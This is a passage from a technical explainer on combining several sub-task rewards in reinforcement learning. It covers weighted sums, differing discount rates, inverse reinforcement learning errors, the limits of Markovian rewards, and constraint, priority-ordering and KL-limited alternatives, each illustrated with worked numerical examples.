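Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS on a version of the rabbit game, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. With mismatched rewards, the additive agent settled on poor policies in all three. In the rabbit game, the food module's rewards were so large that the agent ignored the predator and died quickly. Arbi-Q was unaffected by the scales but learned slowly and also ended up with worse policies. GRACIAS learned good policies faster than either. They deliberately picked a mismatch that hurt the additive agent, so its poor results may not be typical.

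When the rewards were comparable in scale, the additive agent did well in the rabbit game and at first learned slightly faster than GRACIAS, because it had no weights to learn. It still failed on Qbert after long training. Gupta and colleagues attribute this failure to the fixed weights, since a sub-task can matter a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another.

They also explain why fixed weights can be enough for the rabbit. The predator module assigns the same value to all moves that don't lead to immediate death, so the food module needs only enough weight to break the tie. By that reasoning, it shouldn't matter if the predator module's reward is too large, but Simpkins and Isbell found that it did matter in their version. This is probably because a module that looks several steps ahead assigns slightly higher values to safe moves that lead further from the wolf, and multiplying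 that difference by ten can be enough to outweigh the food module's values.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a single network, without modules, on the overall reward. It eventually played about as well as GRACIAS, so the overall reward was enough for the agent to learn how to balance the sub-tasks. Learning was faster with modules, and faster still when a module was already trained.

### How designers choose weights in practice

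Most designers choose the numbers by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. The paper also cites a review of autonomous driving research by Knox and colleagues, in which every publication surveyed reported using trial and error.

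Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These numbers determine how much drinking counts relative to eating, much as weights would.

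Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such reward functions with different discount rates, learning rates (how far the agent adjusts its estimates after each experience) and training algorithms. They judged each reward by how long agents trained on it went without hunger. Some rewards did very well in one setup and badly in another, and their rankings were largely uncorrelated across setups. Weights that a designer has tuned may therefore suit only the algorithm and settings used for the tuning.

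They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings themselves. Of the experts, 68% overfitted their rewards to their other choices. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they had intended, even though the task was simple.

Booth and colleagues traced some of these errors to how the experts thought about reward. The experts typically used the numbers to judge each situation against the others, while the algorithm adds the numbers up over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 for being fed and not thirsty, and 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, because the second seems nearly as good. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking then collects about 0.8 at most steps. Eating would add only 0.2 per step, and the agent could get thirsty while far from the water,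 so it may collect the most reward by never eating.

Some newer methods start from a designer's reward and correct it by asking people which of two runs they prefer. If the runs cover the whole task, the answers contain information about the trade-off between sub-tasks that separate demonstrations of each sub-task can't provide. When several people answer, their preferences also have to be combined, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the standard way of fitting one reward to all their answers violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

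## Why does the discount rate change what a combined reward asks for?

The discount rate determines how much a delayed reward counts. Rewards from two sub-tasks rarely arrive at the same time, so changing the discount rate shifts the balance between them, much as changing their weights would.

### A robot tempted by a shortcut

In this made-up example, the grid robot can reach its charger by two paths. The short path crosses lava at step 2 and arrives at step 3. The safe path arrives at step 10. Reaching the charger pays 1 and ends the run, and touching lava costs w. The returns are:

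short path: γ² − γw

safe path: γ⁹

The robot takes the safe path if γ⁹ > γ² − γw, that is, if w > γ − γ⁸. This threshold is about 0.07 when γ is 0.99, 0.47 when γ is 0.9, and 0.64 when γ is 0.69.

The discount rate matters only when the two rewards are added together. If only the charger counts, the short path is best at every discount rate between 0 and 1, and if only the lava counts, the robot stays off it at every rate.

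As γ falls, the threshold rises to a peak of about 0.65, when γ is 0.74, and then drops, so a less patient robot is not always more reckless. Lowering γ shrinks the distant reward on the safe path more than the near one on the short path, which favours the shortcut. But the lava comes one step before the charger, so a lower γ also makes the charger count for less relative to the lava, which favours the safe path. If w is 0.55, the robot avoids the lava when γ is 0.9, walks through it when γ is 0.69, and avoids it again when γ is 0.5.

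The pattern also depends on how the charger gives reward. If it gives a reward of 1 at every step the robot stays there, and the run never ends, the short path gives the robot seven extra steps of charging, so w has to be larger than γ + γ² + … + γ⁷.

| Discount rate γ | Lava cost needed if the charger pays once | Lava cost needed if it pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 6.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 4.70 |
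| 0.69 | 0.64 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

In the second version, the most patient robot needs the strongest deterrent, because it cares most about the extra charging.

A designer who works this out can leave a margin in the lava penalty. When the charger gives its reward only once, a penalty of 1 is enough at any discount rate and on any map, because the robot always incurs the penalty before it collects the reward. A reward learned from demonstrations has no such margin built in.

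### A learned reward that fails on a new map

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues showed this on their coloured grid. They removed the water and the drying tiles, leaving only the sub-task "recharge and avoid lava". They then applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits a reward to the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible. The method could use three yes-or-no features: whether the robot was on lava, whether it was on a charging tile, and whether it was wet.

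With a discount rate of 0.69, the path with the highest return avoided the lava and reached a charger. After the charging tile in the top left corner was removed, the path with the highest return went through the lava, even though the reward and discount rate were the same and the robot could still reach another charger safely.

In the shortcut example, if the safe path arrives at step 20 instead of step 10, the lava penalty needed to make it the better choice rises from 0.47 to 0.75 at a discount rate of 0.9, so a penalty of 0.5 is no longer enough. Demonstrations show at most that lava is worse than the detours people made on the original map, not how long a detour would still be worth making.

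Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that a different discount rate would have kept the robot out of the lava. But someone would have to notice the problem and find that rate, and learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid such tuning. Their example uses one reward on one small grid, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Sub-tasks with different discount rates

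So far, both sub-tasks have had the same discount rate, so adding their returns is the same as adding their rewards at each step and discounting the total. This is no longer true when the discount rates differ.

Different discount rates can arise naturally. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple, who may not be equally patient. He notes that earlier methods for merging tasks assumed equal rates without justifying the assumption. Some newer work allows the rates to differ. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, gives each objective its own discount rate in its formal description of the problem.

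Pitis's main example is about procrastination. Each day an agent can either work or play. Play pays 0.5 with a discount rate of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly in the present. Work pays 0.3 with a discount rate of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway and work tomorrow is nearly as good as work today. Adding the two returns gives these values:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
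| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Playing today adds 0.5 and loses 0.3 by delaying work. Seen from today, playing tomorrow as well would add only 0.25 and lose 0.27. But the next day, the agent repeats the calculation, gets 0.5 against 0.3 again, and puts work off for another day. It does this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

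To follow the best plan, the agent would have to remember that it has already had its day of play. Its situation looks the same every morning, so a policy based only on the current state can't treat the second day differently from the first.

Two sub-tasks with identical rewards can still have different optimal actions if their discount rates differ. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who always receive the same amount of money. If they leave the hotel as it is, each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million once and then earns $6 million a year. Alice, whose discount rate is 2/3, would expand immediately, while Bob, whose discount rate is 1/3, would never expand.

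The plan with the highest total for the two of them is to wait exactly two years. Delaying the expansion by the first year costs Alice 0.67 (in millions, discounted to the start) and gains Bob 1.67. Delaying it by a second year costs her 0.44 and gains him 0.56. A third year would cost her 0.30 and gain him only 0.19. Bob's gains shrink faster because he discounts more steeply. The total is 14.11 for waiting two years, compared with 13 for expanding at once and 13.5 for never expanding. Without memory, the owners could at best decide at random each year. Expanding with a probability of 1/4 gives 13.67. (The paper attaches this probability to leaving the hotel as it is, which would give 13.25.)

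### Why no fixed reward can fix this

We could try to avoid this problem by combining work and play in some way other than adding their returns, but Pitis shows that any alternative has to give up something that seems reasonable. His argument starts from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns several individual preferences and one combined preference, each of which ranks options that may involve chance. Each preference must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Each ranking must be consistent. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not reverse their order. If one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two must be better than it and another must be worse. A preference that meets these conditions ranks options by the expected value of some number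 assigned to each outcome.

The theorem adds one condition to link the individuals to the group, called Pareto indifference. If every individual is indifferent between two options, the combined preference is too. It follows that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Pareto indifference means that the combined value can depend only on the individual values. If everyone values a coin toss between two options halfway between the options themselves, its combined value must also be halfway between their combined values. A rule that always behaves like this is linear, so its weights are the same in every state and for every policy. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

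Pitis then adds dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow to match its preferences when tomorrow comes. The procrastinator violates this condition. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency means today's value can be written as today's reward plus a discount rate times tomorrow's value. Two technical conditions also require the method to work for any set of individual preferences and to give each individual some influence on the result.

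The impossibility theorem states that no method of combining preferences meets all these conditions. The main step of the proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Suppose the agent has chosen today's action and is comparing two plans for tomorrow onward. Let D₁ be how much better the first plan is for sub-task 1, measured from tomorrow, and D₂ the same for sub-task 2. The quantity to calculate is how much better the first plan is for the combination, measured from today.

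One way is to split the combined value into sub-tasks first, and then discount each at its own rate:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

The other is to discount the combined value at its own rate γ first, and then split it:

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

These must be equal for every pair of plans. If two plans are equally good for sub-task 2 but not for sub-task 1, then D₂ is 0 and the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ. (Choosing at random between a better and a worse plan, with the right probabilities, can produce such a tie.) Likewise, two plans that tie only for sub-task 1 give γ₂ = γ. The combined discount rate would have to equal both individual rates, which is impossible if they differ, as they do for work (0.9) and play (0.5).

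When the discount rates are equal, the contradiction disappears and a weighted sum of rewards meets all the conditions. This is an argument for weighted sums, though it doesn't settle how to scale the rewards. A designer can often give every sub-task the same discount rate, but this can change which plan is best. If work and play have the same discount rate, whatever it is, playing every day is the best plan, because play gives a reward of 0.5 a day and work only 0.3. Work counted for more in the original example only because its rewards were discounted more slowly.

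Pitis acknowledges that people have disputed some of the axioms, including dynamic consistency. He replies that standard reinforcement learning already makes stronger assumptions than these axioms, so rejecting them would not justify the standard approach.

### Weights that change with time

The proof depends on the weights being the same today and tomorrow. Pitis's repair is to let them change. At every step, each sub-task's weight is multiplied by its own discount rate and divided by the common one:

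new wᵢ = wᵢ × γᵢ / γ

Suppose work and play both start with a weight of 1 and the common discount rate is 0.9. The weight of work stays at 1, because 0.9/0.9 is 1. The weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, on the second day and to 0.31 on the third. Play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while work is always worth 0.3. The agent plays once and then works forever, as it had planned.

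The combined reward is no longer Markovian in the original state, since playing earns a different reward on different days. To account for this, the agent only needs to store one extra number per sub-task rather than its full history. This number is the factor by which the sub-task's weight has changed. If the discount rates are constant, these factors depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent can store just the step count.

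Bahmani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by taking the sum of the returns as the goal and asking how much memory the best plan needs. The agent never needs to remember more than the number of steps taken, and after some point it can stop counting and do whatever is best for the most patient party, using the others only to break ties. Their algorithm finds this long-run policy first, then works backward through the earlier steps to see where departing from it raises the total. Unless two discount rates are extremely close, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Banning memory lowers the total and doesn't make the problem easier to solve. Deciding whether a policy without memory can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

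The repair doesn't determine the common discount rate. Pitis suggests several options, such as using the highest individual rate, as above, or choosing the rate that keeps the sum of the weights at 1. With equal starting weights, the second option gives a common rate of 0.7 on the first day, which then rises toward 0.9. The choice doesn't change which plan is best as judged on the first day, because a lower common rate comes with higher weights later. It does affect comparisons of how good things are at different times, and Pitis regards it as an ethical question that he can't answer with his theorem.

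A more serious difficulty is that the agent's preferences at the first moment determine what it does at every later one. The agent works on day 100 because of how it valued play back on day 1, even though play on day 100 would be as pleasant as it was at the start. This may be acceptable for a robot with a fixed job, but it is harder to defend for a system that serves people over many years, since their preferences may change or a new generation may replace them.

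Pitis proposes two compromises. One is to reset the weights every N steps. This loses little by the agent's first-day preferences, which heavily discount the distant future. By those preferences, playing once and then working for 30 days is better than working forever, whatever happens afterward. But the agent will play again at every reset.

The other compromise, historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of the past:

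new weight = η × (weight carried over) + (1 − η) × (weight the sub-task would have if starting afresh)

Pitis tried this on a version of the example in which the agent's preferences shift over ten days, from wanting to play right now to wanting to play occasionally. With η at 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day preferences. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. With η at 0, it plays for the first five days before settling into the same routine, which is worth 2.635. A high η thus keeps most of the value by the agent's first-day preferences while letting its later preferences count. These figures come from one small example, and someone still has to choose η.

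### The same problem in groups of people

Economists have studied this problem in groups whose members share one stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if the members differ at all in patience, any method of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator or is Pareto inefficient, meaning that it passes up options that would make someone better off and no one worse off. An early version, *Collective Time Preferences*, applied the result to a single decision maker with several "personalities", which is close to Pitis's procrastinator.

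They also showed that a group that adds up its members' values must be biased toward the present. The work-and-play example shows how this happens. A reward one day away counts 0.5 to one side and 0.9 to the other, or 0.7 on average. Two days away, it counts 0.25 and 0.81, or 0.53 on average. The average falls by 30% over the first day but only 24% over the second, and the daily fall keeps shrinking toward 10%. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies the same effect in a company where a central planner chooses the dividend policy for shareholders who differ in patience.

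In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, participants made such decisions on behalf of others. Three quarters of them were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third acted as if they were adding up the values for everyone in the group.

Later economists found ways around the negative result. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes how Millner and Heal did so in 2018 by requiring only that the planner be time-consistent. The planner can then stick to a plan by using a rule that depends on the date, instead of applying the same rule each day. Pitis's changing weights work similarly. The survey *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* likewise recommends describing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions rather than one.

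### Learning a reward with the wrong discount rate

When a sub-task's reward comes from demonstrations, the demonstrator's discount rate may be unknown, and inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in the assumed rate can make the learned reward badly wrong.

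The problem appears in an example with three states, where an agent can go from the start straight to the end or through a middle state. Suppose we take any reward function, add γ₁x to the reward for entering the middle state, and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. At a discount rate of γ₁, this is potential-based shaping, so the two changes cancel and demonstrations can't reveal them.

At a different discount rate γ₂, the changes don't cancel, and the route through the middle gains or loses (γ₁ − γ₂)x. If γ₁ is 0.90, γ₂ is 0.91 and x is 100, the route loses 1, which can be enough to make the agent go straight to the end. However close the two rates are, a large enough x will reverse the choice.

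Skalse and Abate measure the error with a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the discount rate is wrong, the standard models of how people act on their rewards can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had found these models sensitive to the discount rate, but didn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

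A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's reliability does less harm, because it changes only the scale of the learned reward.

These worst-case results allow for rewards with enormous values of x, which a learning method that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to produce. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these problems, provided that the true reward is still among them. In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of the demonstrator led to smaller errors in the reward. They also cite many studies suggesting that people don't discount at a constant rate, in which case no single value of γ would be right.

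Discount rates can sometimes be learned along with the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share one reward but differ in patience, such as doctors who take patients off a ventilator sooner or later. For one common type of method, they proved that if the discount rates are wrong, either no reward explains the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount rates allowed any reward to fit, so the data often revealed both the rates and the reward. But demonstrations of different sub-tasks can't be pooled in this way, because the method requires the experts to have the same goal.

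Even a reward that works perfectly for its own sub-task can cause problems if the combined task has a different discount rate. Suppose the learned reward for charging includes shaping with a potential Φ that cancels when the discount rate is γ₁. If the combined task has a rate of γ₂, part of the shaping remains and acts like an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time the robot enters a state s′. If γ₁ is 0.9, γ₂ is 0.99 and the tile next to the charger has a potential of 10, the robot receives a penalty of 0.9 whenever it steps onto that tile. This could keep it away from the charger, even though the shaping had no effect on its behaviour when charging was its only task.

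## Which tasks can no weighted sum express, and what can replace the weights?

Some compromises lose under every choice of weights. In this made-up example, a robot has to feed a cat and a dog. It has three policies, and sharing the food between the animals wastes some of it:

| Policy | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0 | 1 |
| Share | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the weights are w for the cat and 1 − w for the dog, the totals are w, 1 − w and, for sharing, 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so sharing never has the highest total.

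This limit doesn't always matter. A robot that tosses a coin each day and feeds one animal averages 0.5 for each, which is more than either animal gets from sharing. Anyone who cares only about long-run averages should prefer the coin. The limit matters if the robot must not act at random, or if every run has to be balanced, as it does here if each animal needs to eat every day.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, separate the two cases by when the agent applies its rule for balancing the sub-tasks. Suppose the rule is to take the worse-off animal's score. If the agent applies it to each animal's average, the coin gets 0.5 and sharing gets 0.4. If the agent applies it to each run before averaging, the coin gets 0 because one animal goes hungry every day, while sharing still gets 0.4.

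Balancing every run can also require memory. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first step gives the agent 4 on one sub-task and 0 on the other, at random. At the second step, the agent chooses which sub-task gets another 4. If it remembers the first step, it can always finish with 4 on each. If it sees only its current state, it chooses wrongly half the time and ends those runs with 8 and 0, so the lower score in each run averages 2. No weighted sum makes the agent prefer the right choice, because equal weights make both choices equally good and unequal weights favor the same choice every time.

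### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

Other reward functions can also fail to express a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the task is to take each action in exactly one state. A robot closing up a building with two doors would face such a task if it had to lock either one and leave the other open for the cleaner.

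Suppose a Markovian reward made both acceptable policies optimal. At each door, locking it and leaving it open would then be equally good, since each choice is part of an optimal policy. But then locking both doors or neither would also be optimal. Logicians call the requirement to lock exactly one of the two doors an "exclusive or".

Abel and colleagues considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of runs. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

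Such tasks aren't rare, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setup, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also found an efficient algorithm for checking whether a suitable reward exists. It calculates how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that give the acceptable policies a higher return than the others, and reports if there are none. The algorithm requires a full description of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

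The usual fix is to enlarge the state. A Markovian reward can express the door task if the state includes one extra bit that records whether the robot locked the first door. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an early algorithm that adds such memory automatically when the designer writes the rewards as logical formulas about the past.

Requiring the agent to remember its past rewards increases the number of states. It also means the agent must keep receiving rewards after training has ended, a drawback that Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy doesn't need rewards after training. Engineers often measure a robot's rewards with thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that won't be available when the robot is in use.

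A learned model that predicts the rewards can help when the agent can't see them, but it changes which policy is best. In the two-step example, the model would predict the average reward for the first step, 2 on each sub-task, so the agent wouldn't know which sub-task was behind. Suppose the agent could choose between this gamble and a safe route worth 3 on each sub-task. It should gamble if it sees its real rewards, because it can then always finish with 4 on each, but take the safe route if it relies on the model. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the model from the start if the real rewards won't be available later.

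### When a single reward is enough

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that, when the state is left unchanged, if any Markovian reward ranks all policies as the combined task does, then some weighted sum of the sub-tasks' rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, no Markovian reward can therefore express maximising the worse of two sub-tasks, putting one strictly before the other, or keeping one above a threshold.

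The result depends on treating a task as a ranking of all policies. If the designer only wants one policy to be optimal, and that policy depends only on the current state and never acts at random, a suitable reward always exists, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But then the designer must already know the right policy. The paper uses the stricter definition, a full ranking, because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

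*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals a Markovian reward can express, and a computer-checked version of the proof is available. The goal must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further condition. Putting the same step in front of any two futures must multiply the difference in their values by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

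The door task violates this condition. The robot should lock the second door if it left the first open, and leave the second open if it locked the first. Under the condition, the first step can't change which second step is better, because multiplying a difference by such a factor can't reverse its sign. Pitis's procrastinator also violates the condition, because its two rewards shrink at different rates.

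Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputes this. At least the claim about risk needs qualifying, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markovian reward can reflect those earnings only if the state includes them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function can't represent two goals as incomparable, since it always ranks one above the other or makes them equal.

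### Setting a limit for one sub-task

A designer can avoid weighing two sub-tasks against each other by setting a limit on one and maximising the other. For example, a delivery robot might have to make as many deliveries as possible while scratching the furniture at most once per run on average.

A common way to train such an agent is to let the weight adjust itself. The agent maximises

deliveries − λ × (scratches − limit)

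where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. If the robot makes too many scratches, the algorithm raises λ. If it makes fewer than the limit, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below zero. Multiplying the delivery reward by ten doesn't change what the task asks for, because a λ ten times larger restores the balance. The number a person has to choose is the limit, which has a plain meaning in the sub-task's own units.

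But a limit on an average allows good runs to make up for bad ones. Bowling and colleagues use this to show that constrained tasks violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is preferred. In a made-up version of their argument, a robot must make as many deliveries as it can while averaging at most 1 scratch per run. A careful policy makes 2 deliveries and no scratches per run, a careless one makes 6 deliveries and 2 scratches, and an idle one does nothing. The careful policy is preferred because the careless one exceeds the limit. If the robot stays idle on half its runs, however, the careless policy is preferred, because it averages 3 deliveries to the careful policy's 1 and its average of 1 scratch is within the limit, even though it still makes 2 scratches on every run when the robot works.

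Multipliers don't fully solve the problem with weights either. Suppose the pet-feeding robot must score at least 0.4 for the dog, do as well as it can for the cat, and never act at random. Sharing is then the best policy. But for every value of λ, feeding only the cat or only the dog gets a higher weighted total than sharing, so training would swing between those two policies.

The designer also needs some idea of what limit is achievable, because λ keeps rising if the limit is impossible to meet. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that it is hard to know in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task.

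Researchers now apply limits to language models too. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that learns from people's preferences, maximises one objective and keeps the others above adjustable minimums. It matched or beat the methods it was compared with on real-world datasets, but still lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a single model to follow a list of target levels, one for each objective. The training penalises the model when its average rewards differ from the targets by more than a threshold. A person therefore has to choose both the targets and the threshold, and the targets are meaningful only if they are on the same scale as the rewards.

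### Putting sub-tasks in strict order

With a strict priority order, the agent does as well as it can on the most important sub-task and uses the next one only to break ties. Nobody has to decide how much reward is enough. Researchers call this order lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to follow such an order. One version keeps separate Q-values for each sub-task. In each state, it discards every action whose value for the top sub-task is more than a tolerance τ below the best. It then does the same with the remaining actions for the next sub-task, and so on. Here is a made-up example with safety first and charging second:

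| Action | Safety | Charging |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.990 | 2 |
| Straight on | 0.985 | 8 |
| Right | 0.600 | 10 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, only left survives the first round, but with 0.01, straight on also survives and is chosen because it scores higher on charging. A person has to choose the tolerance, which is how much safety the robot may give up at one step for any gain in charging, however small.

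These small losses can add up over a run. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues proved that the total loss on the top sub-task is at most τ/(1 − γ) once learning has settled. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 1, which is more than the total safety value in the example. Their proof that the agent exactly follows the order requires a tolerance smaller than the gap between any two actions' values, and a designer generally can't know that gap in advance.

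Another version works with neural-network policies. It trains the policy on the top sub-task, then on the next one, while multipliers keep performance on the first close to the level it reached. The level the robot achieves sets the safety requirement, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The method is meant to produce a safe final policy, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

An agent with a very large weight on safety will still trade some safety for reward. If a disaster has a reward of −1,000,000, the agent will accept an extra one-in-ten-million chance of it to gain a reward of 1. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a stricter preference, in which any chance of disaster, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. They show that no single number can represent this preference, which takes two numbers, the second compared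 only if the first is tied. They also show that optimal policies keep many useful properties of ordinary ones under this kind of ordering, but not under constraints.

Strict priority can make a robot useless, though. If safety comes first, a robot that is safest in its charger would never leave it. The second sub-task affects the robot's choice only when movements are equally safe, which almost never happens if every movement carries a slightly different risk.

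Recent methods extend the idea to other kinds of goal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) allows the top priority to be minimizing the highest cost at any point in a run, with total costs second. The agent then has to store the highest cost so far as part of its state, and a person still has to set a tolerance. *LPPG-RL* (2025) builds priorities into the policy updates. The paper argues that the alternative of finding all the best trade-offs and then filtering them by priority requires too much computation as objectives are added.

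Some developers build the order into the reward, for instance by giving one reward only when the model has earned another. This is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and checks them against nine yes-or-no items, five primary and four secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. By this formula, an idea that meets all nine items gets 5, while one that meets only three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7.

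Ordinary weights would work better here. If each primary item were worth 5 and each secondary item 1, the secondary items could not make up for a missing primary one. This works for a single idea because the checklist has only yes-or-no answers, but it fails for averages over many ideas, where a large gain in the secondary score could outweigh a tiny drop in the primary one.

### Limiting each sub-task's influence

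Abdolmaleki and colleagues' method, MO-MPO, replaces weights with a limit on how far each sub-task may change the policy at each update. It begins by asking how each sub-task alone would change the probabilities of the actions:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q/η)

Each sub-task has its own Q-value. A small η shifts the probabilities strongly toward the sub-task's best actions, and a large η hardly changes them. For each sub-task, the algorithm chooses η so that the shift reaches a limit ε, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). It then trains one policy to match all the shifted distributions as closely as possible.

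The scale of a sub-task's reward cancels out. Multiplying the reward by 20 makes the sub-task's Q-values 20 times larger, but the algorithm also picks an η 20 times larger, so Q/η stays the same.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this with three actions. Two were each best for one of two objectives, and the third was a compromise. With equal preferences, both MO-MPO and a version using a weighted sum chose the compromise. After the rewards for the first objective were multiplied by 20, the weighted version switched to the best action for that objective, even when its weight was 0.1 and the other objective's was 0.9. MO-MPO's choices didn't change.

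The result also held for a simulated humanoid that had to run fast without wasting energy. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, the weighted policies no longer ran well, but MO-MPO's still did. On a real robot arm that had to push a peg into a hole gently, MO-MPO improved at both objectives throughout training, while the weighted versions focused on one at first. The robot arm comparison used only one trained policy per setting. When the objectives didn't conflict and had similar scales, the two methods did about equally well.

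A person has to choose the allowances, and mainly their ratio matters. An allowance of 0.01 for one sub-task and 0.002 for another gives the first more influence. But a person can't tell from the allowances how many deliveries a scratch is worth, or how well the robot will end up doing each sub-task. To see the possible trade-offs, Abdolmaleki and colleagues had to train many policies with different allowances, which takes a lot of compute.

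Ignoring scale has the drawback one would expect from Bhat and colleagues' theorem. Each η depends on the values of all the available actions, so adding a useless action can change how the agent ranks the others.

Methods that merge behaviour must also ensure that the result still makes sense. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a rat that knows two paths to a big piece of cheese, one past a small blue piece and the other past a small pink piece. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big piece, so that it misses both small ones. MO-MPO reduces this risk because its Q-values assume that the robot will keep following the shared policy, not the best policy for one sub-task.

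For language models, *MPO* (2025), an unrelated method despite its name, mixes policies already trained on single objectives. It aims to do as well as possible on the worst-served objective. In a test on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its lowest win rate was higher than that of any other model tested. In one setting, it won 54.9%, 53.1% and 57.1% of comparisons on the three objectives. A person still chooses how far training may move each policy from the original model, and this choice affects the mix.

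### Keeping several combined rewards in play

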